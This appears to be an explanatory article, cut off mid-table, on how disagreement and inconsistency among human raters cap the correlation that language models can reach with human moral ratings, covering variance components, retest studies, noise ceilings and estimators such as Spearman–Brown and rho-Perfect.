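# How human disagreement limits measured agreement between AI models and people on moral questions

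## Moral ratings and why raters disagree

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People ask chatbots moral questions, so researchers have tried to measure how closely the models' moral judgments match human ones. They usually compare the models' judgments with ratings from a panel of people. The panelists often disagree with one another, and the amount of disagreement and the reasons for it affect what the comparison can show.

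### The standard study

In most of this research, researchers write or collect items such as short descriptions of actions, longer scenarios or pieces of text. A panel rates each item on a scale, say from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (entirely right), and the researchers average the ratings for each item. A model then scores the same items, either by answering a direct question or through its embeddings, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent phrases. Phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and researchers can look among them for a line along which phrases run from wrong to right. Finally, the researchers correlate the model's scores with the mean ratings. Researchers cite high correlations as evidence that models learn human moral concepts from text.

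The correlation is usually Pearson's, written r. For items i with mean ratings x and model scores y,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when the line falls. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every score by a positive number. A model that scores from −1 to 1 can therefore correlate perfectly with people who used a scale from 1 to 7.

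An invented example with four items and five raters, A to E, shows what the averaging does.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Mean rating | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Telling a friend a white lie | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Eating meat | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Hitting a stranger for fun | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

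A researcher could ask the model to predict one person's rating, such as D's; the mean rating, as in the standard study; or the response distribution, which is the share of people who choose each point on the scale. The model in the table correlates at 0.99 with the mean ratings, but at only 0.87 to 0.93 with any single person's ratings. The mean rating is 4.0 for both the white lie and eating meat, but raters cluster around 4 on the lie, while nobody rates eating meat at 4. A model could match both means exactly without any information about this difference.

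### What goes into a single rating

Part of any rating comes from the item. Everyone in the table rates returning the wallet above hitting the stranger. Part comes from the rater's general severity. Rater C gives every item exactly one point less than B, so they rank the items the same way. A rater can also hold a particular view of one item. D agrees with B about the white lie and the wallet, and very nearly about hitting the stranger, but rates eating meat 1 where B rates it 6. People also rate the same item differently from one occasion to the next. A might rate the white lie 5 on Monday, just after rating a kind act, and 4 on Thursday.

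Written as a sum, with the average of all ratings as the starting point:

rating = average + item + rater + (rater × item) + occasion

If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up too:

σ²(rating) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(rater × item) + σ²(occasion)

Here σ²(rater) is the variance due to severity ("level noise"), σ²(rater × item) the variance due to personal views of particular items ("pattern noise"), and σ²(occasion) the variance due to inconsistency ("occasion noise"). The terms in quotation marks are from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* sets them out.

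A two-way analysis of variance, the standard way to estimate these components, gives an item variance of 4.93 for the invented table, a rater variance of 0.13 and a remaining variance of 1.47. Differences between items account for 76% of the variation, differences in raters' severity for 2%, and personal views and inconsistency together for 22%. Most of that 22% comes from the ratings of eating meat.

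The analysis cannot divide that 22% any further, because each rater saw each item once. *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models* (2010), a paper on the statistics of item-by-item predictions, similarly notes that what it treats as random noise may combine true noise with an interaction between person and item. Separating the two requires people to rate the same items again. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* uses this method on a non-moral task. When people rated faces for dominance twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, while the ratings of two different people correlated at 0.37. The gap reflects stable differences in personal taste. These differences were small for ratings of gender, where the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79.

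A severe rater, who gives low scores throughout, may be morally strict or may just avoid the top of the scale. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* counts only the interaction between rater and target as evidence of personal opinion and excludes the rater's overall level. The same caution makes sense for moral ratings.

Unclear wording can add to both the personal-view part and the inconsistency. "Telling a friend a white lie" might make a rater think of a remark about a haircut or a cover story for an affair. Two raters who imagine different lies will seem to differ in their morals, and one rater who imagines different lies on different days will seem inconsistent. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports a similar problem in interviews about which of two patients should receive a donor kidney.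 Several participants wanted more information than the descriptions gave and said it might change their answer. A person who fills in the missing details differently from one week to the next will make inconsistent choices without any change of principle. Other participants changed their minds during the interview, including two who, when asked for their reasons, revised their opinion on whether a patient's dependents should matter.

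Few published studies split the variation in plain ratings of right and wrong into its parts. The closest full set of estimates is for moral relevance, the degree to which people regard an attitude as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. In *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) asked three samples of 376 to 621 people about data-gathering technologies in six domains, including healthcare, banking and crime prevention. Differences between people accounted for about 29% of the variation, the combination of person and domain for about 49%, and differences between domains for about 6%. Judgments about who or what deserves moral concern vary for a similar mix of reasons. *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, with 836 participants in four countries, found that the target, the person judging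 and the interaction of the two each accounted for a substantial share of the variation.

The 6% should not be applied to other moral ratings, because the item share of the variance grows with the spread of the items a researcher picks. Six uses of data technology are much more alike than returning a wallet and committing an assault, so there is no single figure for how much people disagree about morality. The relative size of the other two numbers may apply more widely. On these topics, people differed more in which domains they moralised than in how much they moralised overall.

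### How steady one person's answers are

The best retest evidence comes from studies of kidney allocation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions.

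A participant's stability on a pair is the share of times they chose whichever patient they chose more often, so it cannot fall below 50%. On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6%. On three controversial pairs, it was 85.8% to 87.9%, and individual participants ranged from 50% to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

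These figures allow a rough split of the variation in answers between personal views and inconsistency. The variance of a choice between two options is p(1 − p), where p is the share choosing one of them. On the most divided pair, 53% of answers went to one patient and 47% to the other, so the total variance was 0.25. The average variance within one participant's own answers, estimated from the mean and spread of the stability scores, was about 0.10. About 40% of the variation on that pair therefore came from people contradicting themselves, and about 60% from steady differences between people. The other two controversial pairs give nearly the same split. On the uncontroversial pairs, fewer than 1 in 100 answers dissented, and almost all of those came from people who otherwise chose with everyone else. Fifty-two online participants and three controversial pairs are weak evidence for a general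 ratio, but the contrast between the two kinds of pairs makes sense because disagreement on easy cases comes mainly from slips.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for causes of unstable answers. They estimated from all of a participant's choices how much weight that person gave to each feature, and used the weights to score both patients. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores on the controversial pairs. Haste does not seem to be a cause, because on the controversial pairs people took longer when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on the most divided pair). The number of features to weigh did not explain the instability well either, since one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five features, just as the controversial ones did.

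A second analysis used all 60 choices in a session. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Two features of the method help explain why this gap is small. Part of the disagreement within a person comes from the fitting, since even models of a simulated chooser who followed fixed rules without error agreed on only 89% of pairs. The models used to compare different people were also trained on more data, because they used all of a person's sessions rather than one.

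Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight patient features and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their response to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when more features pulled in opposite directions. The range is close to an earlier result from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, reported by Boerstler and colleagues, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their answers to sacrificial dilemmas. In these dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, one must choose whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

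Inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict a single person's choices. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's choices and tested them on that participant's held-out choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their apparent way of deciding than for participants who were stable in both.

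Some of this inconsistency may not be noise. Keswani and colleagues observed that participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Fatigue could explain this, but so could participants working out what they really think. The researchers argue that a system meant to follow someone's values should ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow considered ones, but a record of choices is not enough to tell them apart. Answers may also vary with wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that most framing experiments compare different groups of people, and that only repeated questions to the same person can show how far a change of wording moves that person's judgment. The kidney studies kept the content fixed and shuffled only its order, so they probably understate how much answers would vary if the questions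 were also rephrased.

### Agreement in the moral foundations corpora

Much larger collections of moral ratings record which moral concerns a text expresses. Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, sorts these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). For three widely used corpora, raters marked which of these concerns each tweet, Reddit comment or news passage expressed, without judging whether anything was right or wrong. Their disagreements are about what a text conveys, although raters' own morals can affect how they read it.

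Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared agreement across three corpora. The Twitter corpus has 33,686 tweets and 23 trained raters, the Reddit corpus has 17,885 comments and 6 trained raters, and the news corpus has 54,867 passages and 654 crowd workers. They measured agreement with the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one, so 0 means that pairs agree half the time and 1 means that they always agree.

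| Foundation | News | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Any moral content | not meaningful | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Two raters agree about 86% of the time on care in tweets and about 67% of the time on care in news passages. Rater training probably explains some of the gap. The procedure for the news corpus may also contribute, because each worker looked for one assigned moral foundation and was free to choose which passages to highlight.

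High values in this table can make raters look more reliable than they are. When a concern is rare, two people who almost never tick its box will agree on nearly every text, and PABAK does not correct for that. Sanctity on Reddit has the highest value, 0.83, but when Skorski and Landowska estimated the most probable true labels from all the raters together, they found that the average rater missed 55% of the comments that expressed sanctity. The row for any moral content shows that trained raters of tweets and Reddit comments agreed only about two times in three on whether a text had moral content at all.

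Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, give examples from the Twitter corpus that match the parts of the decomposition quite well. One tweet reports that Freddie Gray, an unarmed man, died after the police beat him. The labels harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral" each came from two raters, and authority and subversion each came from one. The text touches on several concerns, and raters picked out different ones. The slogan "no justice, no peace" received the labels degradation and non-moral, which the researchers regard as clear mistakes. A third tweet welcomes the arrest of six police officers, and the researchers suggest that its label depends on whether the rater sides with the police.

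How much of the disagreement can one predict from the text alone? Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, put this question to the Twitter and Reddit corpora and to a collection of about 9,000 arguments that 38 raters had labelled for human values such as politeness or honesty. They measured disagreement on each text by entropy, which is zero for a label when all the raters or none of them choose it and highest when they split evenly. Then they tried to predict it from four groups of features:

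- complexity, such as length and readability
- polarity, meaning emotion and sentiment
- word choice, including names and morally loaded words
- pragmatic features, such as irony and storytelling

Together the features explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement on Twitter, 10% on Reddit and 3% in the arguments. Complexity explained the most in every corpus, and texts with more sentences drew more disagreement. Irony raised disagreement in the two moral foundations corpora, while a story or personal experience lowered it, perhaps because the moral of a story is explicit. Some features had opposite associations in different corpora. For example, names of people and places went with agreement on Twitter but with disagreement on Reddit. Falk and Lapesa suggest that a name in a short tweet often makes clear what the tweet is about.

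Differences in the raters' values may account for some of the unexplained 82% to 97%. Falk and Lapesa expect raters' backgrounds to matter, but they could not test this because the corpora contain no information about the raters. Chance must also account for some of it, because each text had only three to five raters, and an entropy from so few people would shift if other people, or the same people on another day, had done the rating. The guidelines matter as well. Falk and Lapesa note that the instructions for the value arguments were more prescriptive than those for the other two corpora, and the arguments had already been selected for quality.

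They also checked how well individual raters match the majority label, the verdict chosen by most of an item's panel. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a rater's labels that match the majority with the share of majority labels that the rater also chose. A perfect match scores 1. Scores ran from 0.49 to 0.75 on Twitter, from 0.62 to 0.83 on Reddit and from 0.63 to 0.99 for the value arguments. Even the closest rater on Twitter fell well short of matching the majority label, which serves as the correct answer in the corpus.

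### When a difference of view is noise

Rater D would presumably give eating meat the same rating next month and could defend it, so D's objection is not an error. Whether it counts as noise depends on what the researcher is trying to predict.

Suppose the target is the population mean, the average rating an item would get if everyone in the population rated it. Five raters give only an estimate of that mean. If two people who see nothing wrong with eating meat, and who rate it 6, had replaced D and E, the mean rating would have been 5.8 instead of 4.0, with no change in what the population thinks. The model in the table, which scored eating meat just below a white lie, would then look worse even though its scores were the same. D's conviction affects the estimate as a slip of the finger would, because it moves the panel's average away from the population mean by an amount that depends on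 who happened to be asked. Averaging over more people reduces this error. In a panel of n independent raters, the personal-view variance in the mean rating falls to σ²(rater × item)/n, and the variance from inconsistency shrinks at the same rate. The remaining variance in a finite panel limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor of the population mean could reach.

Asking the same people again can't replace asking more people. Averaging D's ratings over ten sessions would even out their day-to-day variation, but D's objection to meat would still affect the average just as much.

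The effect of rater severity depends on how a study assigns items to raters. If every rater judges every item, a strict rater lowers every item's mean equally, which does not affect correlations. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative teamwork, gives a non-moral example. Four raters scored all 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. These differences cancelled when teams were compared. But Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement that treats such shifts as disagreement, was close to zero, even though the raters' team scores correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.55. If each item goes to a different handful of raters, as often happens in crowd-sourced work, severity does not cancel, and an item rated by three strict raters will look worse than it is.

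If the target is instead D's own view, the rating of 1 for eating meat is the most informative number in D's column because it shows where D differs from other people, and the only noise is D's inconsistency. If the target is a group's view, some of the disagreement is signal and some is noise. For example, if D and E are the panel's two vegetarians, their average of 1.5 for eating meat estimates what vegetarians think. The distance between that average and the other three raters' average of 5.7 is signal, but the one-point difference between D and E is noise. If the target is the response distribution, the model has to predict the split itself.

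Researchers do not always say whether a model should predict the majority label or the distribution of responses, and their choice of method can determine this by default. Mokhberian and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the majority label and removed the texts on which raters disagreed most. Performance improved clearly on Twitter, slightly on Reddit and not at all on news. However, they filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, which removed disputed texts from the test set too, so some of the gain may come from an easier test. Falk and Lapesa kept the disagreement in the Reddit corpus and compared a group of classifiers trained on majority labels with a single classifier trained to match the response distribution. The majority-trained group was slightly better at predicting the majority label, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.71. The single classifier's uncertainty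 followed human disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.29.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) treat disagreement differently depending on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error. Identifying sexist or political language draws on people's own beliefs and experience. For such tasks, Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers should do what they can to remove carelessness and unclear instructions, then keep and analyse the disagreement that remains. Moral ratings also draw on people's beliefs. But researchers who correlate a model's ratings with mean human ratings treat disagreement as noise, which is legitimate if they want to estimate average opinion.

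Rules strict enough to make raters agree can also produce ratings that make little sense to other people. Kraus and Kroll recount how a UCLA project used such rules to classify television programmes by violence. The raters reached high agreement, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

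## How disagreement caps the correlation a model can reach

Even a model whose scores exactly matched the population means would not correlate perfectly with a panel's mean ratings. How far the correlation falls short depends on how much raters disagree and how many of them judged each item.

### From sampling error to a ceiling

Write the mean rating of item i as

xᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ

where μᵢ is the population mean and eᵢ is the sampling error, the amount by which this panel's average happens to miss it. If the raters are a random sample, the error is unrelated to the population mean. The variances then add up, so σ²(x) = σ²(μ) + σ²(e). The covariance between x and μ is simply σ²(μ), because the error contributes nothing to it. A perfect predictor, whose scores are the μᵢ themselves, therefore correlates with the panel's mean ratings at

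r(μ, x) = σ²(μ) / √[σ²(μ) × σ²(x)] = √[σ²(μ) / σ²(x)]

The fraction under the last root is the share of the variance in mean ratings that comes from real differences between items. It is also the correlation to expect between two independent panels of the same size. Their errors are unrelated, so the covariance of their means is again σ²(μ), while each set of means has variance σ²(x). The fraction is thus the reliability of the mean, and

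noise ceiling = √(reliability of the mean)

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a step-by-step derivation by a neuroscientist, proves that, of all functions of the item, the population mean and its rescaled versions can be expected to correlate best with the ratings. The proof covers models that see only the item. A model with information about the particular raters can do better, as explained below. The proof also applies only to correlations with numerical ratings, and accuracy on verdicts such as "wrong" or "not wrong" has a different ceiling.

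Sampling error lowers an imperfect model's correlation by the same factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the general rule, called attenuation, in 1904:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If a model gives the same item the same score every time, its reliability is 1, so the correlation needs correcting only for the reliability of the human ratings. For example, suppose a model correlates at 0.80 with the population mean, and the mean ratings from a sample of people have a reliability of 0.56. The square root of 0.56 is about 0.75, so the model will correlate with those ratings at about 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 recovers the 0.80.

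The formula can also show that noise is too small to explain a result. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant context changed language models' answers to each question in several benchmarks, and found that the sizes of these changes were almost uncorrelated between models. On one benchmark the attenuation factor was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more despite measurement noise.

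A chatbot that samples its answers at random may rate the same item 5 on one run and 4 on the next, which further lowers the correlation it can reach with human ratings. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, dealt with a similar problem in models that predict how authentic an image looks to people. They trained ten copies of each model that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training images. They used the average correlation between the copies' predictions as the model's reliability, and set the adjusted ceiling at the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. With a human reliability of 0.81 and a model reliability of 0.90, the ceiling is 0.85, compared with 0.90 for a perfectly consistent model. Averaging a chatbot's answers over many runs removes most of this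 extra reduction.

### How the ceiling rises with the size of the panel

Averaging over n raters divides the error variance of a single rating by n. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published in 1910. If ρ₁ is the single-rating reliability, the reliability of the mean of n ratings is

ρₙ = nρ₁ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ₁]

Spearman and Brown used the formula to predict how much more reliable a mental test would become with more questions. Here, raters take the place of questions. The formula assumes that all ratings of an item have the same expected value and that their errors are independent and equally large.

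Suppose the single-rating reliability is 0.30, so that two randomly chosen raters correlate at only 0.30 across items.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the mean | Noise ceiling | Correlation of one further rater with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

(The last column applies the attenuation formula to a new rater, and is √(ρ₁ × ρₙ).)

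People in this example disagree a great deal, and by the same amount in every row. With one rater per item, even a perfect predictor can reach a correlation of only 0.55. With a hundred, it can reach about 0.99. Disagreement therefore limits a model's correlation with individuals and small panels, but barely limits its correlation with the mean of a large panel. Going from one rater to ten raises the ceiling by 0.35, while going from ten to a hundred raises it by only 0.09.

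Reliabilities like 0.30 occur in practice. For *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people how strongly properties such as motion apply to words such as "bus". Some raters saw the word alone, and others saw it in a sentence meant to strengthen or weaken the property. Single-rating reliability was 0.40 for words alone, 0.27 in the weakening sentences and 0.24 in the strengthening ones. With eight raters per item, the corresponding ceilings were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85. Kolling and colleagues calculated that a reliability of 0.90, and so a ceiling of 0.95, would take 14 raters per item for words alone and 25 to 29 for words in sentences.

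Reliability can also be so low that a correlation gives very little information about a model. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. When the researchers split the raters at random, the two halves' averages correlated at a median of 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for all the raters together and a ceiling of about 0.30. The interval for the correlation between halves ran from 0.010 to 0.087, which corresponds to ceilings between about 0.14 and 0.40. An AI judge that correlated with these averages at 0.14 could therefore be nearly perfect or rather poor. Averages over broader families of occupations had a reliability of 0.731 and therefore a ceiling of about 0.85.

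But a model can also fall far short of a fairly low ceiling. For *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street images looked, or about seven per image. Their system's correlation with the mean ratings was 0.262, against a ceiling of 0.737. Removing all the sampling error from the mean ratings would raise the correlation only to about 0.36, so disagreement between raters explains little of the system's weakness.

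### Estimating the ceiling from one set of ratings

Researchers do not know the population means, so they have to estimate the reliability from how individual ratings differ. They cannot do this if a dataset contains only averages. Kolling and colleagues also tested their models on an older set of word ratings that came only as averages, so they reported those correlations without a ceiling.

The split-half method simulates a second panel by dividing each item's raters at random into two halves, averaging each half's ratings and correlating the two sets of averages across items. This correlation, r, is the reliability of a panel half the size. The Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2 converts it to the reliability of the full panel, 2r/(1 + r), and the square root of that is the ceiling. Because the result depends on the split, researchers repeat the procedure with many random splits and average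 the results.

Researchers disagree on when to average the results from different splits. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the correlations before applying the Spearman–Brown formula. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* averages the finished ceilings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, recommend averaging after the Spearman–Brown step and before the square root, to avoid adding further bias. The order matters little when reliability is high, but it matters more when the halves barely correlate, because some splits then give negative correlations, which have no meaningful square root. Researchers commonly set those to zero, which pushes the estimate up. The method works best with many items and many ratings of each. The neuroscientist's old laboratory used it with hundreds of images and about 50 repetitions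 per image.

An intraclass correlation gets the same quantity from variances, without splitting anything. In its simplest form,

ICC(1,n) = (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B

where MS_W is the average variance among the ratings of the same item and MS_B is n times the variance of the mean ratings. If items did not really differ, the two would be about equal and the result would be near zero. For words alone, Kolling and colleagues found that MS_B was 6.39 times MS_W, which gives a reliability of 1 − 1/6.39, or 0.84. The formula requires the same number of ratings for every item. Their items had between 8 and 20, so they drew eight at random for each item, repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results. A split-half estimate gave the same ceilings to within 0.005.

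Leave-one-rater-out correlation is the average correlation between each rater and the mean of all the other raters. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, used it alongside an intraclass correlation. Their 304 raters judged how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has, for example, "a defined jawline". They correctly describe the leave-one-rater-out figure as the level of a typical rater, but they also call it a ceiling, although a model can exceed it. With ten raters and a single-rating reliability of 0.30, the figure would be 0.49, while the ceiling for predicting the mean rating would be 0.90.

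The leave-one-rater-out figure is more relevant when researchers score a model against each person separately. For example, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) correlated each model's similarity ranking of six pairs of faces with each participant's ranking. It compared the result with lower and upper estimates of the ceiling, and with a benchmark based on the other participants' judgments.

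With a large panel and a single-rating reliability of 0.30, the leave-one-rater-out correlation approaches 0.55, which is the limit for a model that gives everyone the same answer. A model of one particular person has a higher limit, because that person's steady opinions no longer count as noise. For the ratings of facial dominance in the previous section, two people correlated at 0.37 and the same person on two occasions at 0.62. A model that predicted the population mean perfectly would have an expected correlation of √0.37, or 0.61, with a single person's ratings. A perfect model of that person's steady view could reach √0.62, or 0.79. In brain research, where models often have parameters fitted to each person, some researchers correlate each person with an average that includes that person and treat the result as an upper bound. Maier and colleagues show that a model fitted to individuals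 can exceed it.

### ρ-Perfect

In many datasets the number of ratings varies between items, and raters disagree about some items much more than others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proposed an estimator for such data. For k items, where item i has mᵢ ratings with sample variance sᵢ²,

ρ-Perfect = √{[σ²(x) − (1/k) Σ sᵢ²/mᵢ] / σ²(x)}

The term sᵢ²/mᵢ estimates the squared sampling error of one item's mean rating. Averaging it over items gives the error variance, and subtracting that from the variance of the mean ratings estimates σ²(μ). An item that divides its raters, such as eating meat, adds a lot of error, while one that everybody condemns adds very little. Cumlin assumes that an item's ratings are uncorrelated given the item, and recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

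A direct test of ρ-Perfect would need the population means, so Cumlin used the fact that the squared ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels. He divided the raters in each of four datasets into two groups, calculated ρ-Perfect from one group and compared its square with the actual correlation between the groups' mean ratings. He tested two other measures in the same way.

| Dataset | Actual correlation | ρ-Perfect squared | ICC(2,k) | Subsampling |
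|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.893 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.898 | 0.879 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.326 | 0.716 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.554 | 0.807 |

ρ-Perfect squared is the closest in every row, and slightly low each time. ICC(2,k), another intraclass correlation, is far too high for MovieLens, probably because it assumes equal numbers of ratings and the films had between 5 and 583. Subsampling correlates half of the raters with the full set. It gives high values because every rating in the half is also in the full set, so the two averages share some of the same errors.

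None of the four datasets is about morality, but the algebra does not depend on the subject, and moral ratings often have the features that ρ-Perfect allows for. Its main weakness for moral ratings concerns which raters judge which items.

Cumlin also uses the ceiling to interpret a model's weak spots. A model of speech quality correlated with mean ratings at 0.873 over a whole dataset, where the ceiling was 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling fell to 0.701, so part of the drop comes from noisy ratings and the rest from the model's own errors.

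### When the same people rate every item

Severity does not affect correlations in this design, as the previous section explained. But it adds to the differences between raters within each item, and ρ-Perfect counts all those differences as noise.

Suppose that differences between items account for 30% of the variance in ratings, differences in raters' severity for 30%, raters' personal views of particular items for 20%, and raters' inconsistency for 20%. If each item goes to a different set of three raters, the last three sources all count as error. The reliability of a single rating is then 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.75, as in the earlier table. ρ-Perfect estimates this ceiling correctly.

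If the same three people rate every item, severity doesn't affect the comparison between items. The mean ratings then have a variance of 30 + 40/3 = 43.3, of which 30 reflects the population mean, so the ceiling is √(30/43.3), or 0.83. ρ-Perfect subtracts 70/3 = 23.3 as noise when it should subtract 40/3 = 13.3, so it estimates the ceiling as √(20/43.3), or 0.68. A good model with a correlation of 0.80 would seem to exceed the ceiling when it was actually below it. With ten raters the error is smaller, with an estimate of 0.89 instead of 0.94.

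Subtracting each rater's own average from that rater's ratings before calculating the noise term fixes this problem and restores the figure of 0.83. Maier and colleagues include this step in a checklist for an estimator of the same form as ρ-Perfect that uses repeated brain recordings instead of raters. The split-half method doesn't need this correction, because the severity of each half is a constant and doesn't affect the correlation between halves. Among intraclass correlations, the "consistency" versions leave severity out, while the "absolute agreement" versions, including ICC(2,k), count it as error.

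Crowd-sourced studies often fall between the two designs, with each rater judging some of the items. Subtracting rater averages is riskier in these studies, because a rater who was assigned mostly murders and assaults will have a low average even if they are not strict.

### Reliability is the cap on explained variance

The split-half method estimates reliability, which is the highest share of variance (R²) a model can explain. This is easily mistaken for the highest correlation a model can reach, because the method's output is itself a correlation. A perfect predictor's correlation is the square root of the reliability, r = √(reliability). With three raters and a single-rating reliability of 0.30, the cap on R² is 0.56 and the cap on r is 0.75.

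The ceiling on a model's correlation with mean human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability, but a systematic literature review in the methodological note *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* found that researchers most often take it to be the reliability itself. This mistake makes the ceiling too low, so models look closer to it than they are. Kolling and colleagues avoid it by dividing by the square root. Their main model, an average of four language models, correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.64 to 0.73, which is 75% to 81% of the ceiling. Dividing by the reliability would have given 87% to 93%.

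In an appendix, Wan and colleagues call the reliability of the mean a "natural upper bound" on the correlation of an ideal model, but the equation that follows uses the square root of that reliability, as do the main text and the chart of human reliability. The appendix sentence gives the wrong ceiling through a slip of wording, so the two studies do use the same statistic and the same ceiling.

A model that reaches 75% to 81% of the highest possible correlation explains only 56% to 66% of the variance that a perfect predictor could explain.

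R² can also be defined as one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the variance of the ratings. The cap is the same, but constant errors lower this R². The main model of Kolling and colleagues rated properties about one point lower than people did in two of the three conditions. This difference does not affect its correlation, but it would reduce an R² calculated from the raw errors.

### Agreement between people is not the model's limit

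Researchers sometimes treat the correlation between two people, or between two panels, as the best a model could do. This underestimates the limit, because both sets of human ratings contain sampling error, while a model's scores need not. In the example with a single-rating reliability of 0.30, two people's ratings correlate at 0.30, but a perfect predictor correlates with either person's ratings at 0.55. The average ratings of two panels of three correlate at 0.56, and the perfect predictor correlates with each panel's average at 0.75.

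*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) randomly split respondents to a 2026 survey into two halves, 1,000 times, and measured how well one half predicted the other. On ideological differences across questions, the halves correlated at 0.35. A language model trained on answers from 2024 correlated with a half at 0.47. This was higher than the correlation between the halves but well below the roughly 0.59 (√0.35) that a noise-free prediction could have reached. These are rank correlations, for which the formulas are only approximate.

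For the same reason, a model that scores above a typical rater has not shown superhuman moral judgment. In the 0.30 example, with ten raters per item, one additional rater would be expected to correlate with the mean of the ten at 0.49 (last column of the table). A model would score higher, at 0.54, even if it correlated with the population mean at only 0.60 and so left nearly two thirds of the variance in that mean unexplained.

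To compare the main model directly with human raters, Kolling and colleagues set aside four raters per item and correlated the mean of their ratings with individual raters' ratings, with averages of up to four other raters, and with the model's output.

| Compared with the mean of four raters | Words alone | Weakening sentence | Strengthening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
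| Average of two | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
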